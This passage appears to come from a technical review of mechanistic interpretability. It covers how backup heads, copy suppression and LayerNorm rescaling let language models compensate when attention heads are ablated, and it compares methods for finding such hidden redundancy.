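Even where a single head is the right unit of analysis, removing it may barely change the score. The head may do nothing for the behaviour, later components may have made up for its loss, or it may matter for only a few test inputs. Researchers can usually tell these cases apart from the data, but not from the average score after a single removal.

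### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The best-known example of compensation comes from sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then name one of them again, as in "John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that has occurred only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification and traced the heads GPT-2 Small uses to solve it. The model scored the right name above the other in 99.3% of their prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

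Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones they had already found. Their circuit has 26 heads and works roughly as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. (The induction heads depend on previous-token heads, as usual.)
2. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) read this information and change the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John".
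3. Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.
4. Two negative name-mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the first "John" and the name itself, and the position matters more. Reversing only the position information in their output lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the name lowered it to 1.77.

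When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects of any in the model. They removed the heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that contain three different names and so have no single right answer. Gong and colleagues started from a lower logit difference, 2.57, and removing the same three heads reduced it by 0.28, or 11%.

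After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues measured every head's direct effect again. Several other heads now pushed the output towards "Mary". Eight of them had an effect above 2%, a cutoff the team calls arbitrary, and no other role in the circuit. The team named these eight backup name movers. In the intact model, they behave quite differently from one another.

| Backup heads | Behaviour before the removal |
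|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Much like name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John", and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" |

Few of these backup heads are idle in the intact model. Four already resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 raise the logits of both names, and they look idle mainly because the score is the difference between those logits, where the two increases largely cancel. Rushing and Nanda add that the backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, with no heads removed.

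Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have reacted to the removal. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so removing those three heads did not change their input. Their measured effect could still change, because Wang and colleagues counted routes through later MLP layers as part of a head's direct effect. Head 9.0 is probably better described as a weak duplicate than as a backup.

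When a model has backup heads, removing the primary heads does little damage despite their large direct effects, and the direct effects of some later heads rise. The damage from removing a single head is a poor guide to whether that head is a backup. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by this damage, and the ranking distinguished the eight backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.60, little better than chance.

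### Compensation between whole layers

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produced the backups, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They removed one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer's direct effect changed on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

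In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. The other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The late MLP layers, which lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the removal.

Removing an attention layer can leave the output unchanged for two different reasons. Suppose the layer adds 2 to the right token's logit. If a later layer always subtracts whatever the attention layer added, that contribution never reaches the output. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. If the later layer instead adds 2 only when the attention layer fails to, which they call self-repair, the attention layer's contribution does reach the output in the intact model, and the later layer replaces it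 after the removal. To tell the two apart, one has to look at the later layer before the removal, when it contributes −2 under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

Across all the prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. At layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. The later the removed layer was, the more of the response came from MLP layers, and at layer 23 almost all of it did. So after a late layer is removed, most of the apparent repair comes from MLP layers lowering the logit less than they did before.

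Removing a layer also removes any duplicate heads within it, and the experiment does not show which heads in the later layers compensated. It is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of removing a single head.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from models including several sizes of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They tested each model on up to a million tokens of ordinary text rather than on a narrow task. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

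When Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from the later layers, later components partly made up for the loss of many of them, but the amount of this self-repair varied enormously from token to token. The later components restored little on some tokens and more than the head had contributed on others, where the model did better without the head. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but these had no clear relation to the effect of removing it. Rushing and Nanda also mention, as an informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

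They conclude that people searching for circuits can generally still find the most important heads. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so their measured effects are still the largest even if repair halves them. The exceptions are borderline heads and narrow tasks on which repair is nearly complete, as it is for the name movers.

One mechanism involves no reaction from any later head or neuron. Before the unembedding, a final LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the right answer often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

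$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution. The effect is smaller if the score is a logit difference, because rescaling restores only 2% of the difference between the two tokens.

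Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Their summary describes the figure as a possible share of the repair, which is a different quantity. They calculated it only on each head's top 2% of tokens and capped each token's value between 0 and 100%, because the uncapped averages were meaningless. They advise treating it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

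The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda identify, which they call anti-erasure, is a version of erasure in single neurons. If a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and after head 30.8 was removed, the most helpful one made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. Which neuron helped most varied between tokens. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their effects largely cancelled out. There is no fixed set of repair neurons that an experimenter could switch off along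 with the head.

### Copy suppression

Some attention heads lower the logits of tokens that earlier parts of the model predict. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of GPT-2 Small's two negative name movers, head 10.7, on ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again only because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

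The head's weights support this account. For 96% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head's query represents a prediction of that token, its attention score is highest for the token itself. For 85% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except these two operations, and 76.9% of its effect on the output remained.

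Copy suppression produces self-repair as a by-product. On the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", the right answer, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress that prediction. Without the name movers, there is much less to suppress, so the two heads stop lowering the score for "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that this effect accounts for 39% of the repair among later heads when the three name movers are removed.

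Backup heads supply much of the rest through a different mechanism. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and when they do attend to it, they raise its logit. Negative heads respond partly to the direction in the residual stream that represents the predicted name, but most backup heads hardly depend on that direction.

Removing a single head can also hide that head's suppressing effect. When head 10.7 is removed, more of the copied prediction reaches head 11.10, which suppresses it instead.

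The experiment in which Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened an upstream signal gives a closer view of both kinds of head. The signal was the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which they moved in steps from its normal value towards its value on the same sentence with the names exchanged. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no information about which name is right and −1 for the exchanged names, a later head's contribution is approximately

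$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is what the head contributes regardless of the name movers. A negative $\gamma$ means that the contribution grows as the name movers' signal weakens.

Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Heads 10.2, 10.10 and 11.9 had shallower negative slopes. The slopes of 10.1 and 10.6, two of the heads that already resembled name movers, were too close to zero to distinguish from no response. The response of head 11.10 did not fit a straight line until Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, which would be expected if 10.7 passes much of the signal to 11.10.

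A head can have a negative slope without opposing the right answer overall, as head 10.0, a name mover, does. The slopes show that these heads respond gradually as the signal weakens, rather than only after a complete failure. But the experiment left 10.0 in place, so it would have missed a backup head that acts only when all three name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such heads may exist.

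### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair on the name task into three sources. They removed retrieval heads, a broader group that includes name movers, and compared the contribution removed with the actual fall in the logit difference. The repair is the difference between the two. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from reduced copy suppression, 0.51 from the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and about 0.14 from rescaling by the final normalisation.

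They also tested whether the later heads' responses protected the output. After removing the head, they held the most responsive heads at their normal outputs so they could not react, and let the rest of the model run. The table gives the results in logits for four sizes of Pythia.

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in score | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressing heads held |
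|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, the score rose slightly after the retrieval heads were removed. The score alone would suggest that these heads were useless or even harmful, although they had been contributing 0.8 logits. Nearly all of this contribution was lost when the other heads could not respond to the removal. In the 12B model, about two thirds of the loss reached the output even when the other heads could respond.

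One reason is that the larger models suppress less to begin with, so there is less suppression to release. Standing suppression was about 25% of the logit difference at 410M but only 5% at 12B. The backups in the 12B model still protected the output, but the response was spread over many more heads. Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive response, compared with one in the 1B model. Some of the heads may also have had opposing effects.

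Extrapolating from small models may therefore exaggerate how much compensation hides the effect of removing a head in larger models. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in a second family of models, OPT, but their evidence comes from one task, so large models may compensate more for other behaviours.

### Heads that matter on few inputs

A head can also seem unimportant even when nothing compensates for its removal. Suppose that head A serves a feature that occurs in 100 of 1,000 test prompts. Removing it raises the loss by 2.0 nats on those prompts, which cuts the probability of the right token to about a seventh of what it was, and makes no difference on the other 900. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the loss rises by only 0.2 nats. Removing head B, which helps a little on every prompt, could raise the average loss by the same amount.

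| Prompts | Number | Cost of removing A (nats) | Cost of removing B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 100 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Without the feature | 900 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

An experimenter who keeps only heads whose removal raises the loss by at least 0.25 nats on average will keep head B and drop head A. Yet on the prompts with the feature, removing head A raises the loss almost seven times as much as removing head B. Collecting more prompts of the same mixture does not help, since head A's average stays at 0.2 nats.

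Splitting the test set by feature reveals the effect of removing head A, even with little data. Suppose there are only 100 prompts, ten of them with the feature, and the measured effect varies randomly by about 1 nat from prompt to prompt. The average over all 100 is 0.2 nats with a standard error of 0.12, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Over the ten prompts with the feature, the average is 2.0 nats with a standard error of 0.32, too large to plausibly be noise.

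Real heads can be about this uneven. McDougall and colleagues found that 5% of the tokens they examined accounted for half of head 10.7's reduction of the loss, so its average effect on those tokens was ten times its average over the whole text. In a sample from this 5%, 80% of the cases were copy suppression.

Averaging can also cancel an effect instead of diluting it. Head 10.7 lowers the loss on ordinary text but makes the right answer less likely on the name task, so the head could look almost irrelevant on a test set that mixed the two.

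It is hard to know where to split. The features that a sparse autoencoder assigns to a head can suggest a split, as they did for long and short prefixes in heads 5.1 and 5.5. When they don't, one can sort the tokens by the head's direct effect, as Rushing and Nanda did. Sorting by the damage from the ablation is riskier, because the top of the list will include prompts where the damage was large by chance. Choosing the split on one set of prompts and measuring it on another avoids this problem. Gupta and colleagues similarly chose their heads on 1,000 prompts and tested them on 2,000 new ones.

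Splitting the prompts into subsets does not help when later components fully compensate for a head's removal, because the damage is then small in every subset. If a head has a large direct effect on one kind of prompt, but removing it does no harm on those prompts, compensation is the more likely explanation.

### Separating compensation from artefacts

Some apparent compensation may be a reaction to unusual activations, which is part of the damage that Li and Janson call spoofing. The choice of what replaces the head's output affects how serious this is.

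*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral output for a head. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation keeps that constant, but the experimenter has to choose which texts to average over. An average over the Mary-and-John sentences would still contain the information that one name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. McGrath and colleagues found that the results of resample ablation varied so much between replacements that they had to average over many.

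The methods also disturb the final normalisation to different degrees. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that resampling shrank the scale $S$ on 91% of the tokens they examined, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the logit of the right token even though the head had supported it. Because this head was in the last layer, only the normalisation could have responded, so it would be wrong to infer a backup. For some other heads, the three methods changed the scale by similar amounts. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation fixed.

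Zero ablation may also introduce a false signal. In the scheme of Ahmad and colleagues, if a head's output along some direction is $a$ on one sentence and $a'$ on the same sentence with the names exchanged, then a replacement value $v$ sets the signal's strength to

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

In an invented example, let $a$ be 6 and $a'$ be 2, so that $m$ is 4.

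| Replacement | Value | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 6 | 1 |
| Mean of the two sentences | 4 | 0 |
| Resampled, same name correct | 6 | 1 |
| Resampled, other name correct | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

In this case, mean ablation removes the signal. Resampling within the task either leaves the signal unchanged or reverses it, depending on the draw. Zero ablation supports the wrong name twice as strongly as the exchanged sentence would. A later head with a negative slope will respond to this false signal as well as to the loss of the true one. An experimenter could easily mistake the whole response for compensation.

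Mean ablation is neutral only on average. It fell outside the normal range of signal strengths (−1 to 1) in 8% of sentence pairs for name mover 9.9 and in 40% for 9.6. *Thinking Sparks!* sensibly treats a large effect from zero ablation as evidence only that the model needs the head when the alternative is removing it completely.

But unusual activations cannot explain all of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues found that later heads responded even to small changes within the normal range. Rescaling by the final normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked in larger models. Gupta and colleagues saw compensation even when they left the heads in place and only damaged their weights, by deliberately storing them at poor 4-bit precision. In Pythia-410M, damaging ten heads reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the score fell by only 0.54.

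For the name task, Gong and colleagues used conditional co-ablation, which looks for heads that matter more once a given group is removed. When they removed the name movers, the method found the eight backups with an AUC of 0.94. As a control, they removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, change the output by a similar amount and lie at similar depths in the model. If the backups reacted to any disturbance of that size, the method should have found them again, but the average AUC was only 0.40.

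## Removing heads in groups to find the rest of the set

In GPT-2 Small, removing either the three name movers or their eight backups does little harm to performance on the Mary-and-John sentences. Removing all eleven heads together does about twice the damage that the separate results would suggest. A gap like this shows that the heads depend on one another, and it can help researchers find heads that tests of the intact model missed.

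### Two heads at a time

To see how two heads, A and B, depend on each other, an experimenter needs four scores: with both heads in place, without A, without B, and without both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* defines AND gates (the model needs both heads), OR gates (either head is enough), and ADDER gates (the contributions add up). The table gives an invented example of each. Its last column is the additivity ratio, the drop in score from removing both heads divided by the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

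| Pair | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Sum of single drops | Joint drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-like | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AND-like | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

Mutual and one-way backups both give a ratio above one, because removing a head alone leaves any substitute in place. If the substitutes are nearly perfect, the single drops are close to zero and a little noise can change the ratio greatly. In that case, the joint drop minus the single drops is a safer measure to report.

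A ratio below one has at least three possible explanations. One is that the heads work in series, like a previous-token head and the induction head that reads its output. Removing either head breaks the chain, so removing both does no further damage.

The score may also have hit a floor. If a model answers 90% of prompts correctly and removing either of two heads lowers that to 10%, the two drops add up to 160 points, but removing both heads cannot lower the score by more than 90.

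The third explanation is that the heads oppose each other. Suppose A adds 2 to the score and B, a copy-suppressing head, cancels half of whatever A adds, so the intact score is 1. Removing A lowers the score by 1, removing B raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 1. The signed single effects sum to zero, so the ratio is undefined. Using only the sizes of the changes gives a ratio of 0.5, the same as for a series. The sign of B's effect distinguishes the two cases.

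Gong and colleagues measured the ratio for the name task in GPT-2 Small using drops in the logit difference, which was 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of single drops | Joint drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

A random set of the same size had a ratio of about 1. The effects of removing name movers look almost additive because the backups partly compensate for every removal in the first row, whether of one head or several. We therefore can't learn anything about heads outside the set from a ratio near one. The model keeps about half of its logit difference even with all eleven heads removed, so other components must also support the right answer.

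### How the choice of score changes the ratio

The benchmark of one for independent heads holds only if the score adds up in the same way as the heads' contributions. Logit differences roughly do, apart from the final normalisation. KL divergence, a common measure of how far the model's whole next-token distribution has moved, does not. For a small change $v$ in the logits, it is approximately

$$\text{KL}(v) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top F v, \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

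where $p$ is the intact distribution. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the divergence. If removing A changes the logits by $v$, removing B changes them by $w$, and the two changes simply add, the joint divergence is

$$\text{KL}(v + w) \approx \text{KL}(v) + \text{KL}(w) + v^\top F w$$

Two heads that make identical changes have a ratio of 2, although neither compensates for the other. Two heads with unrelated changes have a ratio of 1, and two that exactly cancel have a ratio of 0. The approximation becomes inaccurate for larger changes. With a vocabulary of two words, an intact logit difference of 2 and two heads that each contribute 1, the exact ratio is about 2.4 rather than 2.

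So a KL ratio above one is not by itself evidence of backup. A better comparison is to add up the logit changes from removing each head alone, compute the divergence that this sum would cause, and check whether removing the heads together causes a larger divergence.

Accuracy can make heads look more or less redundant than they are. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and two independent heads each contribute 2 logits to that lead. The model still answers correctly if either head is removed, but not if both are. Judged by accuracy, the heads look like perfect substitutes, even though their contributions simply add.

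### Conditional co-ablation step by step

Testing pairs works when the researcher already suspects two particular heads. Conditional co-ablation starts from a known set of primary heads and searches every other head for backups:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate head alone and record how the logits change.
3. Put the candidates back, remove the whole primary set $S$, and record the new logits.
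4. With $S$ still removed, remove each candidate again and record how the logits change from those in step 3.
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew between steps 2 and 4.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability $p_t$ in the intact model:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{mean over prompts of } \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t$$

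Subtracting the average $\bar v$ is necessary because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If $\delta z_u$ is the change from removing head $u$ in the intact model and $\delta z_{u|S}$ the change after removing $S$, the head's score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

A head with the same effect in both conditions scores zero, however important it is, so additive heads don't cause false alarms, as they do with a KL ratio. But because the measure squares the effects before subtracting them, it gives higher scores to heads that already have a large effect. If a head's effect on the logits grows from 1 to 1.2, it scores 0.44, while the same increase from 0 to 0.2 scores 0.04.

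The method needs step 3 because a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model. Gong and colleagues' proof of this uses a constructed example. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 after their removal, and let a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$ both have an activation of 1. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1 - q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w$$

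While $q$ is 1, the term with $a_b$ is multiplied by zero, so removing $b$ changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. $b$ also has the same activation as $n$, which does not appear in the formula. When $q$ becomes 0, $b$ supplies all of $w$, and removing $b$ as well eliminates $w$, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

They also proved that the change in a head $u$'s effect includes its interactions with every combination of primary heads. With two primary heads $s$ and $s'$, the change is the sum of $u$'s pairwise interaction with $s$, its pairwise interaction with $s'$, and the three-way interaction that appears only when all three are removed. A backup that acts only after every primary head has been removed would show up in this sum but not in any test of pairs. However, interactions with opposite signs can cancel in the sum.

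### What it found in GPT-2 Small

Conditional co-ablation has an AUC of 0.94 for the eight known backups, but the third version of the paper, from September 2026, gives two different AUCs for the best competing method that used only the intact model. The abstract and main table give 0.815, while the appendix gives 0.665. The appendix value is better documented, since the appendix lists the results for all four sets of prompts. Conditional co-ablation has the higher AUC in either case.

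Most of the advantage comes from comparing effects before and after removing the name movers. When Gong and colleagues applied the same competing method in both conditions and took the difference, its AUC rose to 0.938. Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.758 when it measured effects only after the removal, because heads that had mattered all along still ranked near the top.

Even with an AUC of 0.94, the highest-ranked heads still need checking, since only four of the top eight and about six of the top twenty were known backups. Ranking by the ratio of the two effects instead of their difference put all eight known backups in the top twenty, as expected if squaring favours heads that already matter. Gong and colleagues kept the difference as their default, partly because a ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

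The real backups are also easier to detect than the one in the proof. In the intact model, they put 0.19 of their attention on the right name on average, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Ranking heads by this attention alone identified the backups with an AUC of 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers gave 0.93. But the first ranking requires knowing what the backups should attend to, and neither ranking shows that a head compensates when others are removed.

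The 16 control sets were the best matches among 5,000 random sets of three heads. Gong and colleagues tested them on new prompts, and the average AUC was only 0.40. Other parts of the name circuit were also poor substitutes for the name movers. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave an AUC of 0.69 and removing the induction heads gave 0.36, although each removal caused a loss of about 1.3 logits, over four times the loss from removing the name movers.

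Including wrong heads in the supplied set does more harm than missing some of the right ones. Supplying just one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four heads from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74. It is therefore better to leave out any head that may not be primary.

The known backups account for only part of the recovery. The table gives the direct contributions of the heads to the logit difference.

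| Heads | Before removing the name movers | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads 1.16. Much of the other heads' gain presumably comes from reduced copy suppression. The backups also respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. This nearly linear increase agrees with what Ahmad and colleagues found when they weakened the same signal.

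### Why one study reports 5% and another 11%

Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 11% in this study and by 5% in Wang and colleagues' 2022 study. The percentages differ partly because the two studies started from different logit differences. This study's fall of 0.28 logits would have been only 8% of the 2022 study's starting value of 3.56.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the method. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, whereas Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. The prompts also differed, since Gong and colleagues built their 96 main prompts from a single sentence template. Even within their study, the experiment that weakened the name movers in steps ended with a fall of 0.23 instead of 0.28. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

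### Eight other models

No other model has a documented list of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues used a looser test. In eight models, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used each method to choose ten more heads. They removed all fourteen and measured how much the model's log-probability for the correct tokens fell on repeated random sequences. The table shows this fall divided by the average fall when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

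| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | AtP\* | Next-strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
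| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing randomly chosen heads in all eight models. However, the heads chosen by single ablation did more damage in three of them, as did those chosen by AtP\*, a gradient method. The test also cannot show that the chosen heads are backups, since removing ten more primary heads would do just as much harm.

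In a more direct test on GPT-2 Small, the team removed a primary set and fixed one other head at a time to its output from the intact model, to measure how much of the recovery depended on that head. They tested name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, with three prompt forms each. The method's ranking agreed with the measured recovery in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method may therefore work less well for heads with other functions than it did for name movers.

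### Other ways to search

The main alternatives differ in how much compute they need and in what they miss. The compute estimates below are for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and assume three primary heads for the methods that need them.

| Method | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of heads | 10,296 joint removals | Backups that act only when three or more heads fail |
| Shapley-style averages | Many random subsets of heads | Different gates can receive the same credit |
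| AtP\* with GradDrop | 2 forward and 13 backward passes per prompt pair | Backups with no gradient in the intact model |
| Noising and denoising | About twice the cost of noising alone | Backups that write nothing on the original prompt |
| Conditional co-ablation | 284 forward passes over the prompts | Backups of heads missing from the primary set |

Testing every pair of heads can be practical. Gong and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds to remove each head of GPT-2 Small in turn on 48 prompts. At that rate, removing every pair would take about three and a half minutes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and over 520,000 pairs, which would take about a day at the reported speed. Testing every triple would be impractical in a model that size. On the name task, adding up only the pairwise interactions with the name movers gave an AUC of 0.927, so pairs contained most of the useful information for that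 task.

A head's Shapley value is the average effect of removing it, taken over all the orders in which the heads could be removed. It divides credit fairly but discards the information this search needs. In each of the three invented pairs at the start of this section, both heads have a Shapley value of 1, whether they are substitutes, links in a chain or independent.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a head's output without making the replacement. It multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient of the score, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every head. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that the estimate can miss important heads when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as they do under self-repair. For example, if a head adds 1 directly and later layers subtract 0.9 in response, the total effect is 0.1.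 If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The improved method, AtP\*, includes a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the stream, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When the blocked layer is the one cancelling the direct effect, that effect becomes visible. AtP\* also recalculates the attention softmax when estimating the effects of queries and keys, because gradients give poor estimates when a head's attention is already close to 0 or 1.

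GradDrop can recover a primary head when repair hides its effect, but it cannot find a backup whose gradient is zero along every route. Kramár and colleagues also suggest replacing random subsets of the low-ranked components to bound the size of any effect the estimates missed. This check leaves the high-ranked components in place, so it would not activate their backups either.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for curvature, applied only to components whose linear estimate looks unreliable. The method flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B, and reduced the median error by 10.1%, 23.9% and 30.1% respectively. But even a perfect estimate of single effects can miss a dormant backup, because the backup's true single effect can be zero, as it is in the construction by Gong and colleagues.

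*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* combines two ways of replacing activations. Noising starts from the original prompt and swaps in activations from an altered prompt with a different answer. Denoising starts from the altered prompt and restores original activations. In an OR gate, noising one input has no effect because the other is enough, but restoring one input brings the behaviour back. In an AND gate, noising one input breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one has no effect. In an ADDER gate, noising or restoring one input changes the behaviour. Connections that only denoising finds therefore belong to OR gates, those that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates.

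In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, while AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. On three tasks, including the name task, removing the circuits found with both methods did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The circuits found with both methods also varied less from run to run, which is expected if noising alone keeps an arbitrary member of each OR gate.

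The sorting depends on where the researcher sets the thresholds. If the noising list is much longer than the denoising list, many ADDER connections will appear only on the noising list and be mislabeled as AND gates. The study therefore kept the two lists at equal length, which reduces the problem but does not guarantee the right labels. Denoising also works by restoring a head's original output, so it can't detect a head that wrote nothing on the original prompt. This makes it better at finding duplicates than dormant backups.

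### When no single head can flip an answer

A large group of heads may include backups, even if nobody has looked for them. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text. They showed the models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The models often answered "blue". They analysed only the pictures for which a model answered this question with the usual colour and gave the visible colour when asked about the picture.

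The team ran the model on each picture with two questions, one about the usual colour and one about the visible colour. They then copied each head's output at the last token from one run into the other, one head at a time, and selected the heads that shifted the answer most. In Qwen-VL 7B, they selected 21 of 784 heads. Setting all 21 to zero changed 68.4% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 2.4% of the answers about the visible colour.

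Of the answers that flipped when the whole group was removed, 85.5% did not flip when any one head was removed. Removing the most effective single head flipped 9.4% of all answers. In PaliGemma 3B, which had eight such heads, the corresponding share was 35.3%, and head 15.7 alone accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

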